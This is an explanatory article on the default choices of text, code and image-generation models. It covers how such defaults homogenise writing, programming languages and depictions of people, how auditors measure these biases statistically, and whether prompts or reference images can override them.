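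Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, tested GPT-4o without giving it a particular opinion to promote. They asked 60 people in India and 58 in the United States to write short English texts about a favourite food, celebrity and festival, and an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. In India, 36 participants received suggestions, as did 29 in the United States, and the rest wrote without them.

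The model's suggestions made both Indian and American participants more productive, but the Americans gained more. The suggestions also made the Indian participants' writing more like the Americans'. They shifted towards Western choices, such as Western foods, and described their own food and festivals more as an outsider would. The groups were small, so the size of these effects is uncertain. The study also covers only one model and people who already write in English online.

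The paper illustrates the process with an imagined writer who is about to name the Indian actor Shah Rukh Khan. The tool suggests Sylvester Stallone, and the writer decides that Stallone is good enough. Accepting the suggestion takes one key press, while keeping the original answer requires rejecting the suggestion and typing more. Agarwal and colleagues required participants to type at least one character between suggestions so that they could not complete the task only by accepting them. Commercial tools may not have this restriction.

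Accepting a suggestion also changes the context for the next one. Once "Sylvester Stallone" is in the text, the model will probably suggest boxing films, and the rest of the paragraph moves further from what the writer would have said. In a large group, occasional acceptance is enough to change how often each choice appears. Suppose 30% of writers would name a Western celebrity unaided, and one in five of the others accepts a Western suggestion. The share of Western celebrities then rises to 44%.

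This makes it hard to infer intent from what people accept. The writer who settled for Stallone accepted the text, so a log of accepted suggestions would record a success. Training a model on that log would strengthen the default.

### Languages, libraries and old code

A request for a program usually leaves many technical choices open. *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (2025) asked models to write the initial code for projects in which speed mattered and languages such as C, C++ and Rust would be better choices than Python. Python was still the most used language in 23 of 40 combinations of model and project. Claude 3.5 Haiku and two other models favoured it for four of the five projects.

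Much of this preference probably comes from how common Python is in public code, but companies rarely disclose exactly what code they trained their models on. The preference can be reasonable, since many programmers write a quick version in Python before a fast one in another language, and a user who didn't name a language may not know Rust. But such a user may not realise that the model chose the language, and changing it after months of work means rewriting the program.

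Code models can also suggest outdated interfaces, because their training data include programs written before libraries changed. In 2023, for example, the Python data library pandas removed a long-standing method for appending rows to a table, but many older programs still contain it. A model trained mainly on those programs is likely to suggest the old method, even though it fails in the current version. The project's files often state which version it uses, but this helps only if the tool includes those files in the model's context.

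Sometimes the programmer has already made the choice, for example by loading a charting library at the top of the file. If the model then continues with commands from a more popular library, either it misused the context it had or the tool left out the relevant lines. In a long file, the top may be too far from the cursor to fit in the context.

Evidence of what the user wants can also come after the gap. If a programmer has already written the commands and asks for the missing line that loads the library, an infilling model can use the commands to infer which library is needed, while a model that sees only the text before the gap has to guess a popular one. *Efficient Training of Language Models to Fill in the Middle* names this as one of the main uses of infilling. It also reports that splitting long documents into chunks could leave training examples with no text on one side of the gap,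 and that making the gaps after the split improved the results.

### When the prior beats an explicit instruction

Suppose a prompt asks a model to copy the sentence "I left my umbrela on the train" exactly. The correct answer keeps the misspelling, but "umbrella" is far more common in training text. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) calls tasks like this "strong prior" tasks, because models rely on memorised information instead of following the prompt. Such tasks were among the winners of the Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse than smaller ones.

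More capable models can be worse at copying. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, explains that in copying tasks the wrong answer can be more probable than the right one under the model's training objective. Larger models learn those probabilities better and become more confident, so they give the wrong answer more consistently.

But larger models also get better at following instructions, which works in the other direction. This invented example shows how the two effects could combine:

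| Model | Prior odds of "umbrella" against "umbrela" | Weight of the instruction to copy exactly | Chance of a correct copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 10 to 1 | 30 to 1 | 75% |
| Medium | 200 to 1 | 100 to 1 | 33% |
| Large | 500 to 1 | 10,000 to 1 | 95% |

Real models have followed this pattern. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) tested larger models on the 11 winning tasks, and performance on six of them recovered after an initial decline. When the prompt included one worked example, performance did not keep falling with size on any of the 11 tasks, although on some it stayed flat. *Inverse Scaling* also reports cases where performance improved with size and then declined, so a larger model may not fix the problem.

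Both works cover models from 2023 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence of how often a 2026 model would correct the umbrella. Even rare corrections matter in some jobs. A historian transcribing letters may need every spelling preserved, and a silent correction looks more trustworthy than the original.

### Noticing and rejecting a default in text and images

| | Autocomplete | A whole story or program | An expanded photograph |
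|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing the default | The suggestion appears in grey before the user accepts it | A stock name looks normal in one story, while an outdated command causes an error | Briefs under a blazer stand out, but a plausible wrong jacket does not |
| Editing it | The user types other words | A name takes seconds to change, a programming language much longer | The user has to retouch the picture or generate it again |
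| Rejecting it | The user keeps typing | The user asks again, and may get another lighthouse | The user picks another variation or keeps the original crop |

Text gives users more control over details than images do. A writer can delete one adjective and leave the rest of the sentence alone, whereas regenerating a picture may change other things too. A computer can also test code, but no similar test can show whether a speaker was wearing a jacket.

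Participants in Jakesch and colleagues' experiment could inspect every word before accepting it, but this did not protect them from the slant in the suggestions. Each suggestion could be a reasonable sentence about social media. The slant came from which arguments kept appearing, and a writer who sees only one set of suggestions has nothing to compare them with. An image of a topless festival performer is much easier to recognise as something the user did not ask for.

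When a user accepts a suggestion, the grey text turns black, and readers cannot tell which words the model supplied. The invented part of a photograph is similarly hard to trace.

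## How to audit a completion model's defaults

An audit measures a model's defaults by giving it many similar gaps to fill and counting what it adds. Crikey's test on politicians was a small version, with similar crops and blank prompts. A larger audit of portraits could have these steps:

1. Choose one attribute and define what counts, such as bare legs or a bare midriff.
2. Find or make photographs that match in everything except the group, for example men and women in similar collars.
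3. Crop each photograph at several heights, such as the neck, chest and waist.
4. Leave the prompt blank, then repeat with a neutral prompt ("extend this photograph") and an explicit one ("wearing a grey suit").
5. Generate several completions of each crop and keep them all, including any refusals.
6. Label the completions without knowing which group each one came from.
7. Compare the groups' rates with each other and with a baseline chosen in advance.

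People agree more easily on whether a picture contains a tie than on whether it is sexualised. In *Auditing Gender Presentation Differences in Text-to-Image Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2023) therefore counted how often 15 ordinary items, including boots, skirts and ties, appeared in generated images. Prompts that left the clothes open, such as "A man sitting at a table", measured the model's defaults. Prompts that named an item, such as "A man in boots standing on a skateboard", tested whether the model followed the same request equally well for men and women.

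Cropping a photograph at several heights helps explain a model's default. If the model adds bare legs only when the photograph ends at the neck, it is probably relying on its prior. It is making poor use of the evidence if it still adds them when half a suit jacket is visible.

### Matched photographs

Real photographs of different people rarely match, because lighting, pose and clothing also vary. Lui, Chia and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Diffusion Perturbations for Measuring Fairness in Computer Vision*, used inpainting to make closer matches. They generated pictures of mechanics, chefs, pilots, doctors and firefighters, and a program masked the person in each one. An inpainting model then redrew the person four times, with separate prompts for a Black, Caucasian, Asian and Indian person. The researchers kept a set only if a face classifier assigned all four versions to the intended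 groups, which left 24,000 pictures. Crowdworkers checked 4,000 of these, finding no obvious quality problems in 85% and agreeing with the intended race in 91%.

Lui and colleagues made these sets to test programs that recognise occupations, but with one change the method could also supply inputs for a completion audit. Their mask covered the whole person, so the inpainting model could alter clothing and pose along with race. An auditor who wants to know what a tool adds below a collar should mask only the face and keep the original collar.

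The inpainting model also has its own defaults. If it makes one group look younger or more glamorous, differences in the completions may come from the inputs. Filtering with a classifier also distorts the inputs by removing people who look less typical of their group. Repeating part of the audit with real photographs would help reveal such problems.

### Twenty photographs, ten completions each

Suppose an auditor collects 20 photographs of women and generates 10 completions of each. That gives 200 pictures, but 10 completions of a woman on a beach will resemble one another more than completions of 10 different photographs would. Survey statisticians have a standard formula for how many independent observations such a sample is worth:

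effective number = n × m / [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

Here n is the number of photographs and m is the number of completions of each. The correlation ρ measures how much more alike completions of the same photograph are than completions of different ones. It is 0 if they are no more alike, and 1 if all completions of any given photograph are the same. With ρ at 0.5, the 200 completions give about as much information as 36 independent ones (200 / 5.5).

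| Photographs | Completions of each | Total | Effective number if ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 20 | 20 |
| 20 | 10 | 200 | 36 |
| 20 | 100 | 2,000 | 40 |
| 50 | 4 | 200 | 80 |
| 200 | 1 | 200 | 200 |

Extra completions of the same 20 photographs soon stop helping, so it is better to find more photographs. The iGPT experiment described earlier used five faces for each gender and completed each face eight times. At the same correlation, the 40 completions for each gender would give about as much information as nine independent ones.

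If 30% of the women's completions are revealing, the 95% margin of error is about 6 points with 200 independent completions and 15 points with 36. If the rate is 10% for a similar group of men, also with 36 completions, the margin on the difference is about 18 points, so the 20-point gap is only just statistically significant. Even if none of the women's 36 completions were revealing, the true rate could still be as high as 8%.

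The auditor can estimate the correlation from the results, or avoid the formula by bootstrapping. A program repeatedly draws photographs at random from the sample, sometimes the same one more than once, and recalculates the gap each time. It has to draw each photograph with all its completions, because drawing completions one by one would treat them as independent. Matched pairs usually reduce the margin too, because subtracting the result for one version of a photograph from the result for the other removes the effect of anything they share, such as the beach.

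### Who labels the pictures

Classifiers and human raters both make mistakes when labelling faces. In *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?*, Wei, Gulati and colleagues (2026) audited 56,000 generated faces using the classifier FairFace. In their checks, it was right about gender 97% of the time, race 90% and age group 73%. It was much less reliable for Latino and Indian faces, so they merged these with Middle Eastern faces into an "Others" category. Nineteen human raters also often confused Latino, Indian and Middle Eastern faces, though they identified White, Black and Asian faces with 89–97% accuracy.

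General image-matching models can be worse at details. Zhang and colleagues found that CLIP's similarity scores detected items of clothing poorly. They got results closer to human labels by training a small classifier for each item on CLIP's representations.

Vision-language models can answer more varied questions, but they may disagree on how large a gap is. In *Strike a POSE*, Chakraborty, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5.5 answer the same questions about 800 generated pictures of people at work. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the models' agreement was 0.92 on whether the person was looking at the camera and 0.65 on whether the person was performing a task. Both models found that women were shown performing a task less often than men, by 6 points according to Gemini and 19 according to Claude. No humans labelled these pictures, so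 the study cannot show which model was closer to human judgement or detect errors both models made.

Labelling errors can shrink a real gap or create a false one. If a labeller is right 90% of the time about both revealing and ordinary clothes, a true gap of 30 points shrinks to 24. But if it wrongly flags 15% of fully dressed women and 5% of fully dressed men, it can create a gap of up to 10 points where none exists. Error rates do differ between groups in practice, as with Wei and colleagues' attractiveness classifier, which got 22.7% of female faces and 9.3% of male faces wrong. An auditor should have people check a sample from each group separately.

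Hiding the original face from the labeller reduces the influence of expectations, although the body often still reveals the person's apparent gender. Chakraborty and colleagues told Gemini to write "the person" and never to infer gender, but the image it was given still showed the person.

### The choice of baseline

An audit can find that 30% of completions show a certain attribute, but whether that is too many depends on the comparison.

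| Baseline | What a difference from it shows | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Source image | The completions are inaccurate | The user may not want the original content |
| Training data | The system has amplified or reduced a pattern | The data may be secret, and may be skewed |
| Population | The outputs misrepresent the real world | The result depends on the country and year |
| Even split | The outputs favour one group | Some facts about the world are not evenly split |

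For a source-image baseline, the auditor can crop a full photograph and compare the completion with the part that was removed. In a hypothetical audit, 10% of women's original photographs show bare legs or midriffs, and 25% of their completions do. For men, the figures are 2% and 4%. The gap between women and men is 8 points in the originals and 21 points in the completions, so the model added 13 points. The auditor subtracts the original gap because critics could object that women's ordinary clothes are often more revealing than men's.

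*Stable Bias* (Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues, 2023) shows that changing the baseline can reverse an audit's conclusion. The researchers generated pictures of people in 146 professions and compared them with US labour statistics. To avoid assigning a gender or race to imaginary people, they generated another 2,040 pictures from prompts that named different genders and ethnicities, and used a program to sort these into 24 clusters of similar pictures. They then matched each picture of a worker to the cluster it most resembled. The table shows the share of worker pictures matched to clusters where "woman" was a common prompt word.

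| Professions, grouped by share of women | Women among US workers | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | DALL·E 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 7.5% | 8.5% | 1.4% |
| Middle fifth | 47.1% | 32.2% | 6.0% |
| Highest fifth | 86.8% | 83.0% | 56.3% |

In the professions with the most women, Stable Diffusion nearly matched the workforce, while DALL·E 2 was close to an even split. In the middle group, both models produced a smaller share of women than either the workforce or an even split. The clusters reflect how the models draw someone when the prompt says "woman", so a picture of a woman who doesn't fit that image could end up in another cluster.

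### Rate differences and divergence

For one attribute and two groups, the simplest measure is a rate difference, such as the share of women's completions with bare legs minus the share of men's. When an attribute has several categories, as race and age do, **total variation distance** summarises how far the outputs are from the baseline:

distance = ½ × sum of |model's share − baseline share| over all categories

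The distance between a model's outputs and a baseline is the share of outputs that would have to change category to match the baseline. The world's population is 49.7% female, and 36.0% of the faces from the image model FLUX were female, so its distance for gender is 0.14. SANA's faces were 95.1% female, so its distance is 0.45. The distance doesn't show which group is overrepresented, so a model that produces 20% women is as far from an even split as one that produces 80%.

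Wei and colleagues also calculated Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum of P × log(P/Q) across groups, where P is a group's share in the baseline and Q is its share in the model's output. The divergence is infinite if the model never produces a group that exists in the baseline, as when SANA produced no Black faces. Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids this problem by comparing each distribution with the average of the two, and it stays between 0 and 1.

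The audit covered four Western and four Chinese models, with 1,000 faces from each model for a neutral prompt and another 1,000 for each of six emotions. With the neutral prompt, people aged 20 to 39 made up more than 80% of the faces from six models. This age group was overrepresented relative to both the world's population and that of the models' home regions. Racial skew, however, depended on the comparison population. For example, about 90% of the faces from the Chinese model Hunyuan were Asian, which is far from the share in the world's population but close to the share in China's.

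Counting one attribute at a time can miss a shortage that appears only when attributes are combined. Young Black women make up about 5.3% of the world's population by Wei and colleagues' estimate, but averaged 1.3% of the faces. Four of the models produced almost no Black people, so a simple count by race would have revealed the problem. For the other four, the table shows the share of young Black women expected from each model's own shares of young, female and Black faces if the three attributes were unrelated.

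| Model | Young Black women predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| FLUX | 2.5% | 1.9% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 2.3% | 0.6% |
| Qwen-Image | 2.1% | 1.7% |
| Wan2.1 | 9.3% | 6.4% |

Wei and colleagues say the combination is suppressed in the first three. But FLUX falls short by only about six faces in 1,000 pictures and Qwen-Image by about four, and these differences could easily be chance. The evidence is clear for Stable Diffusion and for Wan2.1, which the researchers treat as an exception because it exceeds the world baseline.

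Wei and colleagues conclude that Western and Chinese models have similar biases, but their main comparison exaggerates the similarity. They found that the averages for the four models in each region differed far less than individual models within a region did. Averages of four models will usually be closer together than single models, because opposite biases cancel. It is fairer to compare individual models throughout. The share of women then differs by an average of 37 points between a Western and a Chinese model, 49 points between two Western models and 35 between two Chinese ones. The conclusion holds for gender, but mostly because the models vary so much within each region.

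Small changes to the prompt also affected who appeared. Adding "angry" raised the share of people aged 40 to 59 from 7.5% to 53.8%. Kolors, a Chinese model, produced 46.2% women with an English prompt and 0.3% with a Chinese one, though neither prompt mentioned gender. An audit in one language may therefore be a poor guide to what users see in another.

### Associations inside a model

The test of internal representations that Steed and Caliskan ran on iGPT is called the Image Embedding Association Test (iEAT). It compares embeddings, the lists of numbers with which a model represents images. Similar images tend to have similar embeddings. To test whether a model associates men with careers and women with family, the program first gives each picture of a person a score:

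s = average similarity to career images − average similarity to family images

It then calculates an effect size:

d = (average s for men − average s for women) / standard deviation of s

To check whether a difference could be due to chance, the program repeatedly reshuffles the people between the two groups and counts how often the new difference is larger than the original. In a trial with 1,000 random groupings of images, 10.3% were significant at the 10% level and 1.2% at the 1% level, about as many as expected by chance.

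For careers and family, the effect size d was 0.62 in the middle of iGPT, a moderately large association, but only 0.04 at the layer that predicts the next pixel. The effect size therefore depends on which part of the model the researchers measure. It also can't be used to calculate how many women the model will draw in suits or bikinis.

The low score may mean that the test does not work at that layer. As a basic check, Steed and Caliskan tested whether iGPT associated flowers with pleasant images and insects with unpleasant ones. They found this association in the middle of the model but not at the final layer. Several of their tests also had fewer than ten images per group, so they could easily miss a real association. An embedding test can help a developer find where a model represents a stereotype, but completions are much better evidence of what users will get.

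### Finding differences nobody listed

An audit that checks only a prepared list of features, such as skirts and ties, will miss differences that aren't on the list, such as posture. Chakraborty and colleagues built a method called POSE to search for differences without such a list. They gave four image models pairs of prompts for 20 occupations. The prompts in each pair differed only in whether they asked for a man or a woman, and both pictures started from the same random noise. Gemini then described each picture under eight headings, including activity, gaze and objects, and a program grouped similar phrases into 533 to 599 concepts per model. The researchers fixed this list of concepts before comparing men with women, so they could not choose concepts because they showed a gap. Gemini then checked every picture for every concept.

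All four models more often showed men doing the work and women posing or idle. Men were also shown more often with tools, such as a firefighter's hose, and with watches and glasses. The differences in activity were absent from portraits with no occupation, so they came from the combination of gender and job. Women looked younger than men in 79 of the 80 combinations of model and occupation, although no prompt mentioned age.

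The models were much less consistent in which occupations had the largest gaps. Rank correlations between models were 0.04 to 0.45, so Chakraborty and colleagues conclude that an audit of one generator does not transfer to another. Some of the disagreement may be noise, because each occupation had only 50 pairs. The general direction of the gaps transferred, but a developer could not use one model's results to decide which jobs to check in another.

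They also tested a correction, Early Attribute Marginalization. An image model settles the layout of a picture in its first steps. During those steps, the program averages the model's predictions for the man and the woman:

early prediction = ½ × (prediction for "man" + prediction for "woman")

After that, it follows only the user's prompt. It therefore generates the woman from a layout that suits either gender. The method needs no retraining and takes about 1.2 times as much computation.

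| Model | Gap score before | Gap score after | Job-related gap remaining | Requested gender kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.0 | 0.42 | 0.03 | 38% | 95% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 0.61 | 0.02 | 28% | 100% |
| FLUX.1 | 0.56 | 0.12 | 42% | 99% |
| PixArt-Σ | 0.83 | 0.14 | 40% | 100% |

The gap score fell by 79–97%, but this overstates the improvement because differences in opposite directions can cancel out. The job-related gap, which adds up the size of every difference regardless of direction, fell by 58–72%. On Stable Diffusion 2.0, an earlier method called Fair Diffusion cut the gap score to 0.02 but increased the job-related gap by 29%. In one pair of janitors, for example, the woman now mopped while the man stood idle.

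Early Attribute Marginalization also had side effects. Men appeared at work 2 to 6 points less often, which accounts for part of the narrowing of the gap. Perceived skin tone changed in about half of the pairs. Differences in expression and clothing fell by only 13–28%, probably because the model determines them later. The method has not been tried on photographs, where the visible face and shoulders already determine part of the layout.

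### When a closer look changes the explanation

Twitter used to crop photographs automatically for previews, centring each crop on the point where a model predicted people would look first. Cropping removes content instead of adding it, but auditors of either kind of tool have to explain the patterns they find. *Everyday algorithm auditing* (2021) describes a complaint that the tool kept men's heads in view but focused on women's chests. Critics saw this as a "male gaze" that treated women as sexual objects.

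Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra (2021), in *Image Cropping on Twitter*, examined the crops of 100 photographs of women and 100 of men. They chose tall pictures with more than one eye-catching area, which were more likely to be cropped badly. At most three crops per gender missed the head, and those centred on details such as jersey numbers and badges. The pattern was similar for both genders and in a smaller set of pictures that showed more skin.

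This weakens the male-gaze explanation, since a number on a shirt can draw a crop to a woman's chest without any sexual association. It does not rule the explanation out, because the set with more skin had only ten pictures per gender, and Yee and colleagues, who worked at Twitter, call the analysis preliminary.

They did find other disparities. When a picture combined a White woman and a Black man, the crop favoured the woman 64% of the time. The stated margin of error, one percentage point, is based on 10,000 random pairings, but these reused fewer than 2,800 photographs. As with repeated completions, the true uncertainty is larger, because different photographs could change the result. Twitter removed the cropping tool in May 2021, according to *Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits* (2023).

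### Closed products

Luccioni and colleagues could not tell whether DALL·E 2 was changing their prompts or filtering its outputs, or whether they were using the same model from one day to the next. Someone testing a closed photo editor can face the same problem. Without access to the weights, training data and processing steps, outsiders cannot calculate a training-data baseline, run an embedding test or switch off one component to see whether a default disappears. If the product shows three options, they may not know how many others it generated and rejected. Many products also don't let users fix the random seed, so outsiders cannot repeat a completion exactly.

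Outsiders can still measure the finished product. They should record the date, account, settings and any version number, and save every output. They should also test the groups in a mixed, random order, because if they test all the women on Monday and all the men on Tuesday, an overnight update could look like a gender difference.

Auditors can detect changes to a product by running the same small set of photographs through it on several dates. If the share of revealing completions falls from 30% to 5% between March and June, and the sample is large enough to rule out chance, something in the product has changed, though not necessarily the model.

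## Whether prompts and reference images override the default

A user who doesn't want a model's default can describe something else in the prompt, or supply a reference image that shows it. Both are forms of conditioning, so the default returns when the next user leaves the detail open. An override is reliable if it passes three tests:

1. It works for every group of people.
2. It leaves the requested edit intact.
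3. It needs no knowledge that an ordinary user lacks.

A user might ask an image editor for a professional headshot and add "keep my skin tone". This instruction is not a reliable override if it works for White users but not for Black users, if the editor keeps the skin tone but no longer adds a suit, or if only a specialist would know how to phrase it.

### Clocks at ten past ten

Watch advertisements have shown 10:10 for decades, and image models tend to draw clocks the same way. This default is harmless and makes a good test, because anyone can check whether the hands show the requested time. In October 2026, for *It's Always 10:10*, Cazzaniga asked 52 models for pictures of three identical clocks without giving a time. All three clocks showed 10:10 in 67% of the pictures.

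Cazzaniga also asked the 20 most current models to show 2:35, 6:50 and 11:20.

| What the user supplied | All three clocks correct | All three at 10:10 |
|---|---|---|
| No time | Not applicable | 69% |
| The times in digits | 34% | 21% |
| The position of each hand in words | 30% | 18% |
| The same words and a drawing of the three dials | 75% | 2% |

Two of the models could not use the drawing. With digits alone, the other 18 got 38% of pictures fully correct, so the drawing roughly doubled their success rate. Describing the hands in words took more effort than typing digits and had no measurable benefit.

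Digits moved clocks away from the 10:10 default more often than they produced the correct time. Of the individual clocks, 25% still showed 10:10, 43% were correct, and about a third were wrong in some other way. Results differed greatly between models.

| Model | Clocks at 10:10 when no time was given (of 27) | Fully correct pictures with digits (of 9) | With words and the drawing (of 9) |
|---|---|---|---|
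| GPT 2.5 Sunburst | 4 | 9 | 9 |
| Seedream 5 Pro | 24 | 9 | 9 |
| Ideogram 4.5 | 6 | 0 | 7 |
| MAI Image 2.5 | 27 | 0 | 9 |
| Flux.2 Max | 27 | 0 | 3 |

The strength of a default is therefore a poor predictor of how hard it is to override. Seedream 5 Pro nearly always drew 10:10 when the prompt didn't specify a time, but drew every requested time correctly when the prompt gave it in digits. Ideogram 4.5 seldom drew 10:10, yet never drew all three requested times correctly when they were given in digits. An audit that used only prompts with no specified time would miss this difference.

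In six pictures from a pilot test, the model wrote the requested time on the clock as text but left the hands at 10:10. Cazzaniga suggests that models can register the request without being able to turn it into hand positions. The experiment did not test this explanation.

A repeat with 12 of the models on another platform gave similar results, with 54% fully correct from digits and 81% with the drawing. Some models also copied the drawing's flat style, so part of the improvement may come from simpler dials being easier to draw or read. AI models read the clocks and agreed on 96% of them, but no person checked a sample of the agreed readings. *Continuous Angular Control in Text-to-Image Generation via Geometric Token Encoding* (2026) also found that several models cluster around 10:10 whatever time the prompt requests. The default is still common, but the best current models can override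 it from text alone.

### Wine glasses filled to the brim

Image models have also had trouble drawing a completely full wine glass. OpenRouter's *Media benchmarks*, which compare image models, include this test because nearly all photographs of wine show a glass about a third full.

The evidence on current models is anecdotal. In the OpenAI forum thread *Why Can't ChatGPT*, a user wrote that the problem had affected DALL-E and no longer seemed to occur with the company's newer image model. In *Follow Up*, a user of Google's Nano Banana 2 reported asking for a "full glass of wine" and getting one with space at the top. The user then wrote a longer prompt asking for no gap below the brim.

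That first result may not have been a failure to follow the prompt, since most restaurants would call such a glass full. Only the second wording, "level with the rim", specifies the level and so tests whether a model can override its default. A user may not realise that "full" is ambiguous until they see the picture.

### When the surroundings outweigh the prompt

In inpainting, the visible part of the picture can also override the prompt. *HD-Painter* (Manukyan, Sargsyan and colleagues, 2023) calls this "prompt neglect". The model may fill the hole with background or extend a nearby object that the mask partly covers. In one example, the model was given a prompt for a boat but extended an animal instead.

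To measure this, the researchers took 10,000 masked objects from a photograph collection, used each object's name as the prompt and had a detector check whether the object appeared in the result. The object appeared in 51% of the pictures from Stable Diffusion 2.0's inpainting model and 59% of those from the DreamShaper inpainting model. These requests should have been fairly easy, because the original photographs contained the objects. But the detector probably missed some objects, so the true success rates may be higher.

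*FreeInpaint* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2025) attributes prompt neglect to training. Developers often train inpainting models by masking random areas and supplying a caption for the whole picture. A model can usually restore a masked patch of grass from the grass around it, so it learns to rely little on the text. *MTADiffusion* (2025) gives a similar explanation and reports that models tend to fill the mask with background instead of the requested object.

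The shape of the mask can also work against the prompt. Manukyan and colleagues noticed that when a mask had a recognisable outline, Stable Diffusion's inpainting model tended to match the outline rather than the prompt. Wang and colleagues warn that a mask's shape can reveal what the user removed. Someone who traces a person to replace them with a plant may therefore get another person. A looser mask hides the person's shape, but many users would assume that a more precise one works better.

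HD-Painter reduces prompt neglect without retraining the model. It changes the scores that determine how much each visible patch affects each missing patch:

new score = c × old score

Here c is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how well the visible patch matches the prompt. If the user asks for a boat, a patch of water keeps more of its influence than a patch showing an animal. This adjustment and a second one, which concentrates the prompt's effect inside the mask, together raised DreamShaper's success rate from 59% to 68%.

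Gong and colleagues object that HD-Painter's focus on the prompt often makes the picture less coherent. Manukyan and colleagues' own aesthetic scores rose slightly, from 4.96 to 5.00. But those scores measure how attractive a picture is, not whether a new object fits the scene, so they don't rule out a loss of coherence.

Prompt neglect is in a sense the opposite of the error in the half-covered portrait described earlier, where the model gave the visible pixels too little weight and added blond hair. An organiser who asks for a "grey suit" below a visible T-shirt collar needs the model to follow the prompt and still produce a believable join at the neck. Gong and colleagues found that the same prompt can succeed or fail depending on the starting noise, so generating the picture again is worth trying and needs no expertise.

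### Prompts that contradict a stereotype

Early image models sometimes failed to follow prompts that contradicted a stereotype. In *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale*, Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues (2022) asked Stable Diffusion for "a white poor person". Most of the pictures showed people with darker skin, combined with features such as blue eyes. A request for an African man and his "fancy house" produced a simple or broken-down building, and changing the wording to "mansion" did not help.

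The researchers also added "from diverse cultures" to prompts. This made pictures of software developers and flight attendants more varied, but pictures of terrorists kept features that the researchers associated with Middle Eastern people. They suggest that the model treated "diverse" as meaning different from White Americans. If so, the phrase would help only where the default was White, and could reinforce other stereotypes.

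These results are now mainly of historical interest because newer models follow instructions better. Bianchi and colleagues also chose striking examples and did not measure how often each counter-stereotypical prompt failed. But their examples show that a learned association can override what the user asked for, even when the prompt is clear.

### Describing the person in the photograph

If an editor tends to change a person's appearance, the user could describe that appearance in the prompt and ask the editor to keep it. Seo, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Evaluating Demographic Misrepresentation in Image-to-Image Portrait Editing*, the current version of their study of unequal race changes in edited portraits. They repeated 500 of their edits with a description of the source portrait added before the original request.

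Vision-language models wrote the descriptions, which covered skin tone, face shape, eyes, nose, lips, hair and anything distinctive, such as glasses. The description of one Black woman mentioned deep brown skin, a round face, a broad nose and braided hair. The descriptions did not name a race, because the researchers thought a label might trigger stereotypes.

The paper's main results by race cover only one editor, FLUX.2-dev. Model judges scored race change from 1 (none) to 5 (complete). The last column of the table adds 1 to the reported fall because the average after the fall can't be below 1 on this scale.

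| Source portraits | Race changed without the description | Reported fall in race-change score | Lowest possible starting average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 16.7% | 1.48 | 2.48 |
| Indian | 18.5% | 1.23 | 2.23 |
| Latino | 15.1% | 1.08 | 2.08 |
| Southeast Asian | 15.1% | 0.88 | 1.88 |
| Middle Eastern | 17.9% | 0.79 | 1.79 |
| East Asian | 9.6% | 0.56 | 1.56 |
| White | 1.3% | 0.06 | 1.06 |

These drops are too large to be consistent with the paper's other figures. FLUX.2-dev's average race-change score was 1.62 in both the full study and the sample of 500, so even a perfect fix could lower it by only 0.62. Yet the reported drops average 0.87 across groups of about the same size.

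The percentages in the table, which come from the paper's appendix, also make the fall for Black portraits implausible. If a change means a score of 2 or more, the average can be at most 1.67 when 16.7% of portraits changed. If it means a score of 3 or more, the average could reach 2.48 only if nearly all of the changed portraits scored 5 and nearly all the others scored 2. Every picture would then have to score 1 after the description was added.

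The table may cover only edits that had already gone wrong, which would explain the high starting scores. The main text describes a sample that preserved the mix of groups and prompts, but according to the appendix, the researchers reran "cases with observed drift". Selecting bad results would also exaggerate the benefit of the new prompts, because each rerun produces a new picture, and a second attempt at an unusually bad result will tend to be better regardless of the prompt's wording.

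Human ratings are more believable. Across the 500 pairs and all three editors, the description lowered the average race-change score by 0.14 points from about 1.45, which removed roughly a third of the change that raters had seen. Skin-tone, gender and age changes also fell, by 0.05 to 0.17 points. Raters often disagreed, but the reductions were statistically significant.

The description also lowered people's average score for edit success by 0.43 points, from about 3.65 out of 5. Seo and colleagues attribute this to the description limiting how much the editor could restyle the person. That limit could also explain some of the reduction in race change, since an editor that changes less of the picture is less likely to change the face. A fairer test would compare only pairs in which the two edits succeeded equally well.

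Seo and colleagues interpret the small improvement for White portraits as evidence that the editor defaults to White features. The unequal rates of race change before the description was added are better evidence for this than the unequal improvements afterwards. Race had changed in only 1.3% of White portraits, so the description had almost nothing to correct. Reliability depends on how much change remains in each group, and a group that started with more could improve the most and still have a higher rate than the others.

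Users may not know that an editor is likely to lighten their skin or narrow their nose, or that a detailed description could help. A product could write the description automatically, as the researchers' program did. Otherwise, the extra work falls mostly on the people the default serves worst, which Seo and colleagues call an unfair burden.

### Reference images of a face

A photograph specifies a face much more precisely than words do. Many people have a round face, broad nose and braided hair, so an edited portrait could match the whole description and still show a different person. The scores for race, gender, skin tone and age would not measure that difference.

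Some generators can take a picture of a person as a reference alongside the prompt. The picture gives the model strong evidence about the face, but the model may not use it. The three portrait editors that Seo and colleagues tested received a photograph of the person and still changed apparent race in 8–13% of results. Using several references does not necessarily solve the problem either. Cazzaniga cites *MultiRef* (2025), an evaluation in which models had persistent difficulty generating pictures from more than one reference.

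In the clock experiment, a reference drawing greatly improved the hand positions, but some models copied its style even though the prompt told them to use it only for the angles. If the reference were a selfie, the same tendency could preserve the T-shirt and bad lighting that the user wanted to replace. This is only an analogy, because a clock has two hand angles to get right, while people notice very small changes in a familiar face.

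The best reference image for the speaker on the conference poster is the uncropped photograph, because if the organiser can get it, the model doesn't need to fill in anything.

### Instructions during generation

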